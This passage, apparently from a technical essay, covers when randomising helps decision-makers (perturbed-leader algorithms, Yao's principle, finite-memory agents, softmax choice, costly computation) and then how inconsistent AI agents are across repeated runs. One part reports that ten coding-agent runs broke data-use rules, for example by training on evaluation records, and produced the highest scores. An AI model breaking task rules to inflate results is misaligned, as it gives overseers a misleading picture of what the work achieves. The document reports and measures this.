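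Kalai and Vempala fix the policy by adding noise to the totals. In each period, the agent draws a random number for each option, subtracts it from that option's total and chooses the option with the lowest result. The numbers come from an exponential distribution with density εe^(−εx) and mean 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the mean is 10, which is much larger than a lead of half a unit. The agent in the table then picks the leader only 52.4% of the time, and its total loss over 1,000 periods is about 524.

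The noise has to be large enough to hide the alternation but small enough not to hide a real difference between the options. To prove that both are possible, Kalai and Vempala imagine that the agent draws its random numbers once, before the first period, which leaves its expected loss unchanged. While the same option stays in the lead, the agent's loss grows by exactly as much as that option's total. The agent's total loss can therefore exceed the final leader's by at most 1 for every change of leader.

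Changes of leader are rare because of a special property of the exponential distribution. If an option leads because its random number is above some threshold v, the probability that the number is also above v + c is e^(−εc), whatever v is. An option that has just cost c therefore loses the lead with probability at most εc, and the expected number of changes is at most ε times the agent's expected cost. The noise may also put the wrong option in front at the end, but this adds at most (ln n)/ε on average. Together these give:

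(1 − ε) × expected cost ≤ cost of the best option + (ln n)/ε

For the alternating costs, the bound is 563, not far above the actual 524. A smaller ε means more noise and fewer changes of leader, but more time spent on an inferior option. Kalai and Vempala write that the more randomness they add, "the more we are deceiving ourselves".

Drawing the random numbers once instead of afresh each period leaves the average loss unchanged but greatly increases the spread. In the alternating example with fresh draws, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the total loss has a standard deviation of about 16. With a single draw, about 95% of agents settle on one option and lose 500. The other 5% draw two numbers so close together that they still follow the leader and lose 1,000. The average is still 524, but the standard deviation is about 108. This larger spread probably matters to someone who runs only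 one agent, though it may not to someone who runs many.

Kalai and Vempala also describe a "lazy" version that reuses its noise in a similar way. It has the same expected loss but typically recalculates its choice only about √T times in T periods. It is safe only if the environment doesn't react to the agent's choices, because an opponent could infer the noise from them.

The randomised weighted-majority algorithm gives a similar guarantee for a short list of options. The perturbed leader saves much more computation when each option is a plan made of many parts. Suppose a driver crosses a city of 20 by 20 blocks every day and learns each evening how long every stretch of road took. There are about 138 billion routes that never double back, and a direct use of weighted majority would keep a weight for each. The grid has only 840 stretches of road. Kalai and Vempala add random noise to the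 total time so far for each stretch and run an ordinary shortest-path program once a day. Other researchers had already found efficient ways to imitate the weights for shortest paths and some other problems, but each problem needed its own ingenious calculation. The perturbed leader needs only a program that finds the best plan when the figure for each part, such as its travel time, is known.

Some agents can get the benefit of random draws without acting randomly. A factory that makes chairs and tables can average the production plans from many draws, and the more draws it averages, the less its output varies. This works only if the average of two options is also an option, so it wouldn't help a driver choosing between two routes.

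*Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (Wei, 2026) improves the method for an agent that learns only the reward of the action it took. For general sets of actions, earlier versions fell behind the best fixed action by an amount that grew as T^(2/3) over T periods. Wei reduces this to √T. Over a million periods, the shortfall drops from 10,000 to 1,000, leaving aside factors that depend on the size of the problem. Wei achieves this by fitting the noise to the agent's past estimates, and shows that the standard analysis fails for some sets of actions if the noise always has the same distribution. The agent also has to simulate many extra choices each period to estimate what it didn't see, so it needs more than one optimisation per period.

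### How the savings fit with the convexity argument

By the convexity argument, some deterministic option is always at least as good as a random mixture, yet randomness helps in examples from the disk search to the perturbed leader. In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how both can be true. The smallest version of the bit search, with two bits, one of which is a 1, illustrates this. The table gives the number of reads needed to find the 1.

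| Program | String 10 | String 01 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the left bit first | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Read the right bit first | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Toss a coin to decide | 1.5 on average | 1.5 on average | 1.5 |

Each deterministic program needs two reads on its worse string, while the coin-tossing program averages 1.5 on both. But if the two strings are equally likely, tossing the coin gains nothing, and if the string is 10 with probability 70%, reading the left bit first takes 1.3 reads on average and beats the coin. Yao's principle generalises the table. For any finite set of inputs and programs:

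lowest worst-case expected cost of a randomised program = highest, over all input distributions, of the lowest average cost of a deterministic program

The left side describes a programmer who commits to a randomised program before an opponent chooses the hardest input for it. The right side describes an opponent who announces a distribution of inputs before the programmer picks the best deterministic program for that distribution. The convexity argument proves that the left side can't be lower than the right. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, proves that the left side needn't be higher.

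Yudkowsky's and Aaronson's claims are therefore both true. The deterministic program that matches the randomised one may differ from one distribution to another, so the programmer has to know the distribution to choose it. The randomised program's guarantee holds without that knowledge.

The principle also shows a limit on how much randomness can save. If the free blocks on the disk are scattered at random, every fixed reading order that avoids repeats takes just under two reads on average, so no randomised search can guarantee a lower average. A version of the principle with slightly weaker constants covers Monte Carlo procedures, which are allowed to make errors.

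Yao's principle, like the convexity argument, leaves out the computation needed to find the right program. If the errors in a matrix product followed a known distribution, some fixed vector would catch at least half of them, and Freivalds's check would need no random draws. But someone would first have to learn the distribution and search for the vector. And if that vector were (1, 1), a machine that returned Chen's faulty 2 × 2 product would pass the check every time.

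## The case that agents short of memory or time should randomise

The convexity argument assumes that an agent needs no time to find the best option and has enough memory to carry it out. Icard drops these assumptions and gives two reasons to randomise, one based on limited time and the other on limited memory.

The argument from limited time is that an agent should take whatever looks best when it has to stop thinking. Icard calls this "banal but unassailable" and gives the example of a penalty kick, where the kicker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper doesn't choose. With enough study of this goalkeeper, the kicker might predict the dive, but there is no time for that just before the kick, and the goalkeeper may see through a hasty attempt to outguess them. Picking a side at random gives an even chance of success against any goalkeeper who can't see the choice coming. Zollman (2020),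 however, concludes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that it is hard to make sense of choosing at random without accepting some difficult consequences.

Icard's second reason for randomising concerns an agent whose memory stays the same size however much data arrives. Icard does not base the case on running time, even though Freivalds's check saves time. Complexity theorists usually call a problem feasible if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. By that standard, multiplying two matrices is as feasible as checking the product. Most researchers believe that randomness never makes an infeasible problem feasible, and they believe the same about programs whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's size. In both cases, unlike in Icard's, the program gets more resources as the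 input grows.

### What one bit of memory can do

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it repeatedly, and may ask the agent at any moment which coin it is. An agent that remembers every toss can count the tails, which are ten times as common with the second coin. After 100 tosses, its answer is right about 99% of the time.

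Now suppose the agent has only one bit of memory, enough to store its current guess. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, developed the theory of the best agents of this kind, and Icard uses these two coins to explain it. A deterministic agent does best, for the first 200 tosses or so, if it starts by guessing the first coin, switches at the first tails and never switches back. It is right about the first coin only if it has seen no tails, and about the second only if it has seen some, so after n tosses:

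probability of being right = ½ (0.99ⁿ + 1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The agent's accuracy peaks at 85% after 25 tosses, which is as good as an agent with a perfect memory could do at that point. It then falls, because even the first coin lands tails sooner or later, and by 500 tosses it is barely better than chance. A deterministic agent that guesses from the latest toss alone is right 54.5% of the time, regardless of the number of tosses.

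The best randomising agent also switches at the first tails. But after each heads, it goes back to its first guess with a probability of about 0.03. The table shows how often each agent is right.

| Tosses so far | Remembers everything | Never switches back | Uses only the latest toss | Switches back at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85% | 85% | 54.5% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 68% | 54.5% | 77% |
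| 200 | 99.9% | 57% | 54.5% | 77% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 50% | 54.5% | 77% |

The 77% comes from balancing the agent's moves between its two guesses. Let p be the coin's probability of heads, q = 1 − p its probability of tails, and r the probability of switching back after heads. Let s be the share of the time that the agent guesses the first coin. In the long run it must leave that guess as often as it returns to it:

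s q = (1 − s) p r, so s = r / (r + q/p)

The ratio q/p is 1/99 for the first coin and 1/9 for the second. The agent is right when it guesses the first coin and has the first, or guesses the second and has the second. Since the coins are equally likely:

probability of being right = ½ [ r / (r + 1/99) + (1/9) / (r + 1/9) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = √(1/99 × 1/9) = 0.0335. Both fractions then equal √11 / (1 + √11), or 0.768, so the agent is right 77% of the time with either coin.

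With the first coin, tails come up once in 100 tosses and the agent takes about 30 tosses to switch back, so its guess is correct for 100 of every 130 tosses. With the second coin, tails come up once in ten tosses and switching back takes about 33, so its guess is correct for 33 of every 43. A deterministic agent would need memory for a counter to wait that long.

The agent that never switches back does better than the randomising agent until about the 60th toss, so an agent that knew the question would come after 25 tosses would have no reason to randomise. An agent that knew the time of a later question could also ignore all but the last 25 tosses before it, but it would need a clock, which is another form of memory.

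### How much memory a random draw is worth

A little more memory makes up for the lack of randomness in this example. A deterministic agent can count the heads since the last tails and guess the first coin only if the last ten tosses were all heads. It needs 11 memory states, for counts from zero to ten, which fit in four bits. In the long run it is right 78% of the time, slightly more than the randomising agent with one bit. A randomising agent also gains from extra memory, and with only three states its accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 92%.

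For other coins the gap is much larger, and Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that it has no upper limit. For any number of memory states, there are problems on which every deterministic agent of that size is hardly better than chance while a two-state randomising agent is almost always right. For example, if one coin lands tails once in 100 million tosses and another once in 10,000, the same calculation as before shows that an agent that switches back with a probability of one in a million after each heads is right 99% of the time. A deterministic agent with a handful of states can't count anywhere near a million heads.

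Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that this argument has a limit. For any given problem, the best deterministic agent needs only a fixed number of extra bits to be more accurate than the best randomising agent, however much memory the randomising agent has. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the problem is chosen after the memory size is fixed, because here the problem is fixed first. If a problem requires five extra bits, that is a large increase for an agent with one bit and a negligible one for an agent with a billion.

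Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a few extra bits can still multiply it many times. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, 2020) shows that the ratio between the rates at which deterministic and randomised agents' error probabilities fall as they get more states can be arbitrarily large. The case for randomising is therefore strongest for very small devices, or for agents that must track so many quantities that each gets only a few bits.

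### Drivers who can't remember the last junction

A shortage of memory also matters when an agent has to spread its actions out over time. Icard returns to the driver at the stop sign and adds 34 signs. Driving through any of them still costs 2 units in fines on average. Wear on the car now builds up, so stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, which costs 27.1 on average.

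A driver with no memory of earlier signs can't follow that plan. The only deterministic rules left are to stop every time, which costs 28.1, or never to stop, which costs 71 (70 in fines, plus 1.1⁰ = 1). If the driver instead goes through each sign with probability 10%, the average cost is 1.09³⁵ + 7, or 27.4. This recovers most of the difference between always stopping and the best plan. The saving is small, though, and a driver who could count to three could follow the best plan without randomising.

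The convexity argument doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that a mixture of complete plans is no better than the best plan in it. Tossing one coin before the trip to choose between always stopping and never stopping would be such a mixture, and would cost at least 28.1. Tossing a new coin at every sign produces trips with a few scattered drive-throughs, a kind of trip that no deterministic driver without memory can make.

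The best-known puzzle of this type is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver on a motorway comes to an exit but can't remember whether they have already passed another that looks the same. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Continuing with probability c at each exit gives 4c(1 − c) + c² on average. This average reaches its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3, so randomising gives a better average result than either deterministic rule.

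Programmers use the same idea to summarise data too large to store. Icard describes a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people came in during the year but has no room to keep a list. The owner picks a random function that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, and stores only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't affect the result because the same name always gives the same number. With n different customers, the smallest number is typically around 1/n, so its reciprocal is an estimate of n. A single estimate is within a factor of two of the true count slightly less than half the time, but the owner can run several such functions at once and combine the results. No deterministic method with comparably little memory can approximate the count for every possible sequence of customers.

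Some evidence suggests that animals behave randomly when they run short of memory. In an experiment that Icard describes, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking a left and a right key in balanced patterns. The pigeons learned to alternate when they had to use each key equally often, and to repeat left-left-right-right when they had to balance all four possible pairs of pecks. Balancing all eight triples requires a cycle of eight pecks, and no pigeon learned one. Almost all ended up pecking in sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. This fits the argument from memory, but the pigeons may just have failed to find the cycle, and Icard allows that both explanations could apply.

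### Deciding after one sample

When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to estimate its total baking time, their answers vary about as much as real baking times do. Each person seems to recall one or a few cakes instead of working out the best estimate. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* whether this could be a sensible way to decide when time is short.

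An agent must choose between two options, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel, and only one is right. Let p be the probability, given everything the agent knows, that the more promising option is the right one. An agent that does full inference picks that option and is right with probability p. An agent that samples instead imagines one possible state of the traffic, drawn according to its beliefs, and picks the best route for that case. It is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.7 this is 58%, the same as for the card player who bets on blue 70% of the time, a strategy Yudkowsky treated as an elementary error.

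Vul and colleagues' reply is that the error may be worth making if it saves time. The agent doesn't know in advance how hard each choice will be, so they take p to be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Full inference is then right 75% of the time. For an agent that draws an odd number of samples k and follows the majority, the average works out as:

probability of being right = 3/4 − 1 / (4(k + 2))

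One sample gives 66.7% accuracy, three give 70% and five give 71.4%. So the first sample provides two thirds of the accuracy that sampling can add to a blind guess. The next table compares correct choices per 1,000 units of time, where a unit is the time it takes to draw one sample.

| Samples per choice | Right | Correct choices if acting takes 10 units | Correct choices if acting takes 100 units |
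|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 60.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 47.6 | 6.8 |

If acting takes a units, one sample beats three whenever (2/3) / (a + 1) is greater than (7/10) / (a + 3), which holds when a is below 39. An agent should therefore decide after a single sample unless acting takes more than 39 times as long as imagining one possibility. If acting takes less than three units, the agent should act without sampling at all.

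The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a wrong choice does. This calculation assumes a wrong choice only wastes time. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best only while acting takes less than nine units. People seem to adjust in the right direction. Vul and colleagues examined 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off, and estimated from the choices how many samples people were using. The estimates were higher where more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

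A few samples can miss a rare disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which one of six chambers holds a bullet. An agent that imagines one outcome will fail to consider the bullet five times in six, and an agent that imagines three will miss it 58% of the time. They suggest sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants and correcting for this when averaging, though the agent must already know which outcomes are dangerous.

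Strictly, Vul and colleagues argue for stopping early, and the noise is a side effect. An agent that drew its one sample with a fixed seed would be just as fast. They also assume that each sample is an independent draw from the agent's exact beliefs, and producing such a draw can itself take a long calculation.

Stopping early matters more because full inference is often infeasible, not just slow, as Liu (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. The agent in Liu's model knows how the world produces the signals it sees, as an investor may know how a company compiles its accounts, but still has to work out what a particular signal implies. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no feasible program can always find the best action unless one action is best in every possible state of the world. This is true even if there are only two possible signals.

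Random simulation avoids the problem when the number of possible signals is small. The agent simulates each state many times, records the resulting signals, and picks the action that would have done best in the simulations that produced the signal it received. With enough simulations, its average payoff comes within any chosen percentage of the best possible, with any chosen level of confidence short of certainty. Liu leaves open whether a deterministic program could do the same. Randomising can't help an agent that insists on exactly the best action, because every action it might draw would have to be the best one.

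### Where softmax choice comes from

An agent that can't examine every option still usually has habits or hunches to start from. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe deliberation as a move away from such a starting point and charge the agent for the distance. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x without thinking, P(x) the probability after thinking, U(x) the utility of x, and T the price of deliberation. The agent chooses P to maximise:

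Σ P(x) U(x) − T Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from Q. The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a search. If an agent halves its options twice, the probabilities multiply but the effort of the two steps should add, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

To find the best P, take the derivative with respect to each P(x), with a constant m to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

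U(x) − T ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) − T − m = 0

Solving for P(x) and choosing m so that the total is one gives:

P(x) = Q(x) exp(U(x) / T) / Σᵧ Q(y) exp(U(y) / T)

If the agent starts with no preference, Q is the same for every option and cancels out, which leaves the softmax formula with temperature T. Choosing at random with these probabilities is the exact solution to the agent's problem. The convexity argument doesn't apply because the charge, unlike expected utility, is not a simple average over the options.

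A commuter takes the usual route 90% of the time out of habit and a new one 10% of the time. The new route is better by 2 units, and T is 1.

| Policy | Chance of taking the new route | Expected utility | Charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the usual route | 0% | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Follow habit | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Softmax | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always take the new route | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

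Always taking the better route would require more effort in deliberation than it is worth to the commuter. If deliberation took a third as much effort, a commuter choosing by softmax would take the new route 98% of the time.

Ortega and colleagues also give a way to make such a choice without comparing all the options. The agent draws an option from Q and accepts it with probability exp((U(x) − U*) / T), where U* is the highest utility any option could have. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In one of their simulations, the agent faces a million options with utilities between 0 and 1, most of them in the lower half. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent would need about 19 draws on average and get an average utility of 0.89. It would need the same number of draws for a billion options with the same spread of utilities.

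The saving in this example comes mainly from looking at only a few options, and the random acceptance adds nothing. An agent that made 19 draws and kept the best would get 0.90. Softmax is the best choice only if the cost function for deliberation is the Kullback–Leibler formula, and Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, show that this is one of many reasonable cost functions. Another replaces the logarithm with the squared change, (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x). Softmax gives every option some chance at any temperature above zero, but under the squared penalty the commuter takes the new route every time once the penalty is weighted lightly enough. So a limit on deliberation doesn't by itself imply that an agent should act randomly.

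Language models use the same formula to pick tokens, but this derivation doesn't show that their sampling is optimal. A token's score doesn't measure how useful the token would be, and a developer can set the temperature without considering how scarce computation is.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Thinking uses time and memory, and so does deciding how much to think. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent that subtracts a penalty for deliberation from each option's utility has only created another problem to solve perfectly. Solving that problem also takes deliberation, which needs its own penalty, and so on without end.

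In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by leaving the designer to decide which program an agent should run. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on its hardware would do better in its intended environment. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no real machine can manage in a complicated environment. It is also not enough for a program to find the best action eventually. They give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

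Whether randomness helps depends on the hardware. For a coin-guessing agent with one bit of memory and a random device, the best long-run program switches back with probability 0.0335. With a few more bits, a different program is best. Finding the best program may be very hard, but the designer only has to do it once, and the agent can then use it for every decision.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. A researcher states the problem a mind has to solve, the operations available to it and the resources each one uses. The researcher then works out which procedure makes the best use of those operations and compares it with how people behave. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis.

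One objection to that last step is that such models can fit almost anything. Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct a goal that makes it optimal. In the softmax model, if an agent chooses among options with nonzero probabilities P(x), then setting U(x) = T ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) makes those probabilities optimal for any default Q and any temperature T. Choice frequencies from a single situation therefore can't show that an agent is making good use of limited resources.

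Different limits can also explain the same behaviour. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, discuss why people give early evidence too much weight. If reading each new piece of evidence slightly lowers an agent's utility, the agent will stop reading once it is fairly sure, so later evidence has no effect. They note that the economist Andrea Wilson found similar biases in agents that read everything but have only a few memory states. The bias is rational in both accounts, and we can't tell from the bias alone which is correct.

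The models become testable when a researcher holds the assumed effort of thinking fixed and changes something else. If the new route's advantage doubles to 4 units while habit and temperature stay the same, the commuter should take it 86% of the time instead of 45%. Taking it 60% of the time would contradict the model, unless the researcher then decided that thinking had come to require more effort. The comparison of 25 experiments with different stakes was a loose test of this kind.

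In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis objects that the approach considers too few kinds of model, because it usually assumes that people approximate the standard solutions to problems of statistical inference. Both objections can be correct, since researchers may have too much freedom in choosing the costs and still leave out the procedure people actually use.

### When randomising has a price

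Icard assumes that drawing random numbers uses none of the agent's resources. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, drop this assumption. In their model, each player in a game chooses a program, and running it reduces the player's winnings. In their rock-paper-scissors example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Running a program that always makes the same move reduces the player's winnings by 1, and running one that randomises reduces them by 2.

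Players are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In the ordinary game, this happens only if both pick each move with probability one third. With these costs, there is no equilibrium. If one player randomises, then by the convexity argument some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent's program and costs 1 less, so the player would switch to it. Neither player can therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning and could switch, at no extra cost, to the move that beats the other.

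Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the game is finite in the relevant ways. But free coin tosses are not always enough if the programs have to finish. An earlier version of the paper, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), notes that no fixed number of fair coin tosses can produce three exactly equal chances, because the number of possible results is a power of two, which three doesn't divide. A player can toss twice, assign a move to three of the four results and start again after the fourth. This takes fewer than three tosses on average but isn't guaranteed to finish. If the player defaults to rock after 10,000 tosses without a result, the chances are so nearly equal that an opponent can gain almost nothing from the difference.

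*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that in repeated games of pure conflict like this one, the number of random bits players need in equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They can't draw a few random bits at the start and stretch them over a long match, at least against an opponent with unlimited computing power to spot the pattern.

How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty for randomising. In Halpern and Pass's example, the penalty equals the most a player can win in a round. If it were a thousandth of that, a player who stopped randomising would gain only a thousandth of a win per round, and two randomising players would be very nearly in equilibrium. But a player who stopped randomising and kept making the same move would lose every round once the opponent noticed.

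## The case that noise makes AI agents unreliable

The arguments for randomising are mostly about an agent's average result, but a person who relies on the agent may see only one run. A customer who asks for a refund can't average over five attempts, and a company that gives an agent the same job every week wants an acceptable result every week. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

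Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The two measures move apart quickly for an agent with an 80% success rate.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
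|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.99999% | 11% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test every attempt and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company that runs the same task every day without checking the results.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^5, the chance that it succeeds on all five attempts at a task, is about 33%. If it instead always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 is 80%. An average success rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from about 33% to 80%.

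*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) estimates pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

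OSWorld is a set of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The other 42% or so it solved on some attempts and not on others. The same agent's average success rate in a three-run test was 57.6%. If it had had that chance of solving every task, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them in all ten attempts.

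### Whether reliability has risen with capability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model had that setting.

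The main measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. Other measures compare runs by how often the agent used each type of action, the order of its actions, and the time and money each run took.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both tests. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. An overall index, which also covers technical faults, reworded instructions and the agents' confidence in their own work, rose only slightly in 24 months, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none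 on GAIA. Some parts of the index improved noticeably, including how well the agents' stated confidence matched their success rates.

However, the consistency formula can give a better agent a lower score. An agent that always fails a task scores a perfect 1 on it. A better agent that solves the task half the time scores 0, although most users would prefer it. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat even while the number of tasks that agents solve every time increases.

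In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from a test called Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so half of the tasks that a single run might have counted as successes were unreliable. On another ten tasks, it sometimes earned partial credit and sometimes failed, but never passed.

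In a second set of runs, with 50 of the tasks and five models, unstable tasks with a recorded pass scored lower on average when repeated, while those with a recorded failure scored higher. This is regression to the mean. For example, a task that the agent passes half the time is recorded as a pass only if the recorded run was lucky. The changes in the two groups nearly cancelled out, so the average over all tasks hardly moved.

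Even five runs give only a rough measure of stability. In the first set of runs, 25% of Sonnet's tasks changed between pass, partial credit and failure. In the second set, 46% did. That was 23 tasks, while Sediqin and colleagues would have expected about 13.

They also examined newer models on Terminal-Bench, a test of 66 command-line tasks, using five runs per task from its public leaderboard.

| Model | Tasks passed in the earliest run | Of these, tasks with mixed results over five runs |
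|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |

In total, 68 of the 180 passes were unstable. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed more tasks than their predecessors, and a smaller share of their passes was unstable. But nearly half of Fable 5.1's passes were unstable, and on Agents' Last Exam Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5. The leaderboard entries also used different software around the models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

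### The same task 52 times

Five runs per task can show that an agent is inconsistent, but not how its results are distributed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task, in which coding agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each finished program was scored on the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.715. The study paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

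The pairings' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation among runs of a single pairing was larger, at 0.0107. These figures exclude runs that broke the task's rules. Scoring error was only about 0.0005, so nearly all of this variation came from what the agents did.

This makes small comparisons unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate how many runs a fair comparison needs with a standard approximation, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

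runs of each ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The largest difference between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, which would take roughly 65 runs of each to detect.

The noise did much less harm to someone who only wanted a better program, because every run that followed the rules improved on the starting program. However, ten of the 312 runs broke the data-use rules, for example by training on records reserved for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. At that rate, a team that ran an agent three times would have about a 91% chance of seeing no violation.

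### Sampling, unclear instructions and changing plans

Random token choice explains only part of the variation in an agent's results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time and measured how often agents solved an OSWorld task in all three attempts.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
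| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, then plans based on earlier runs | GPT-5 | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 42.4% |

One test removed random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, and also eliminated the effect of batch size on the model's output. This helped two of the three small models and hurt the other. All three still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. UI-TARS-1.5, for instance, succeeded on 29.0% of single runs but completed only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer the model was operating, where small differences on the screen can lead to different actions. In another test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered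 the share of tasks Claude completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Unclear instructions cause inconsistency when an agent interprets a request differently from run to run and the test accepts only one interpretation. Clarifying the instructions raised the three-out-of-three success rate for all three larger models, but part of this gain came from greater ability rather than consistency. GPT-5's single-run success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, so the gap between that rate and its three-out-of-three rate narrowed only from 12.2 percentage points to 10.5, and Kimi's gap widened.

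To improve the agent's plans, a language model reviewed its earlier successes and failures and wrote guidance for the next attempts. After two rounds, this had helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude's tendency to write code led to changes that weren't visible to the reviewing model.

The gains in the table are not shares of a single total, because the sampling test used different models and the plans were tested with the clearer instructions already in place. The clearer instructions and the guidance also used information that an ordinary user wouldn't have. The instructions drew on the program that marks the task, and the guidance drew on correct labels of which runs had succeeded.

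### How a stable score can hide unstable tasks

Some repeated tests seem to contradict the claim that noise makes agents unreliable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve photos, documents and screenshots. The whole test was repeated three times with two models, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi K2.6.

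A total can be stable even if its parts are not, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel. If a test has N tasks, and the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ independently of the others, then:

standard deviation of the score = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / N

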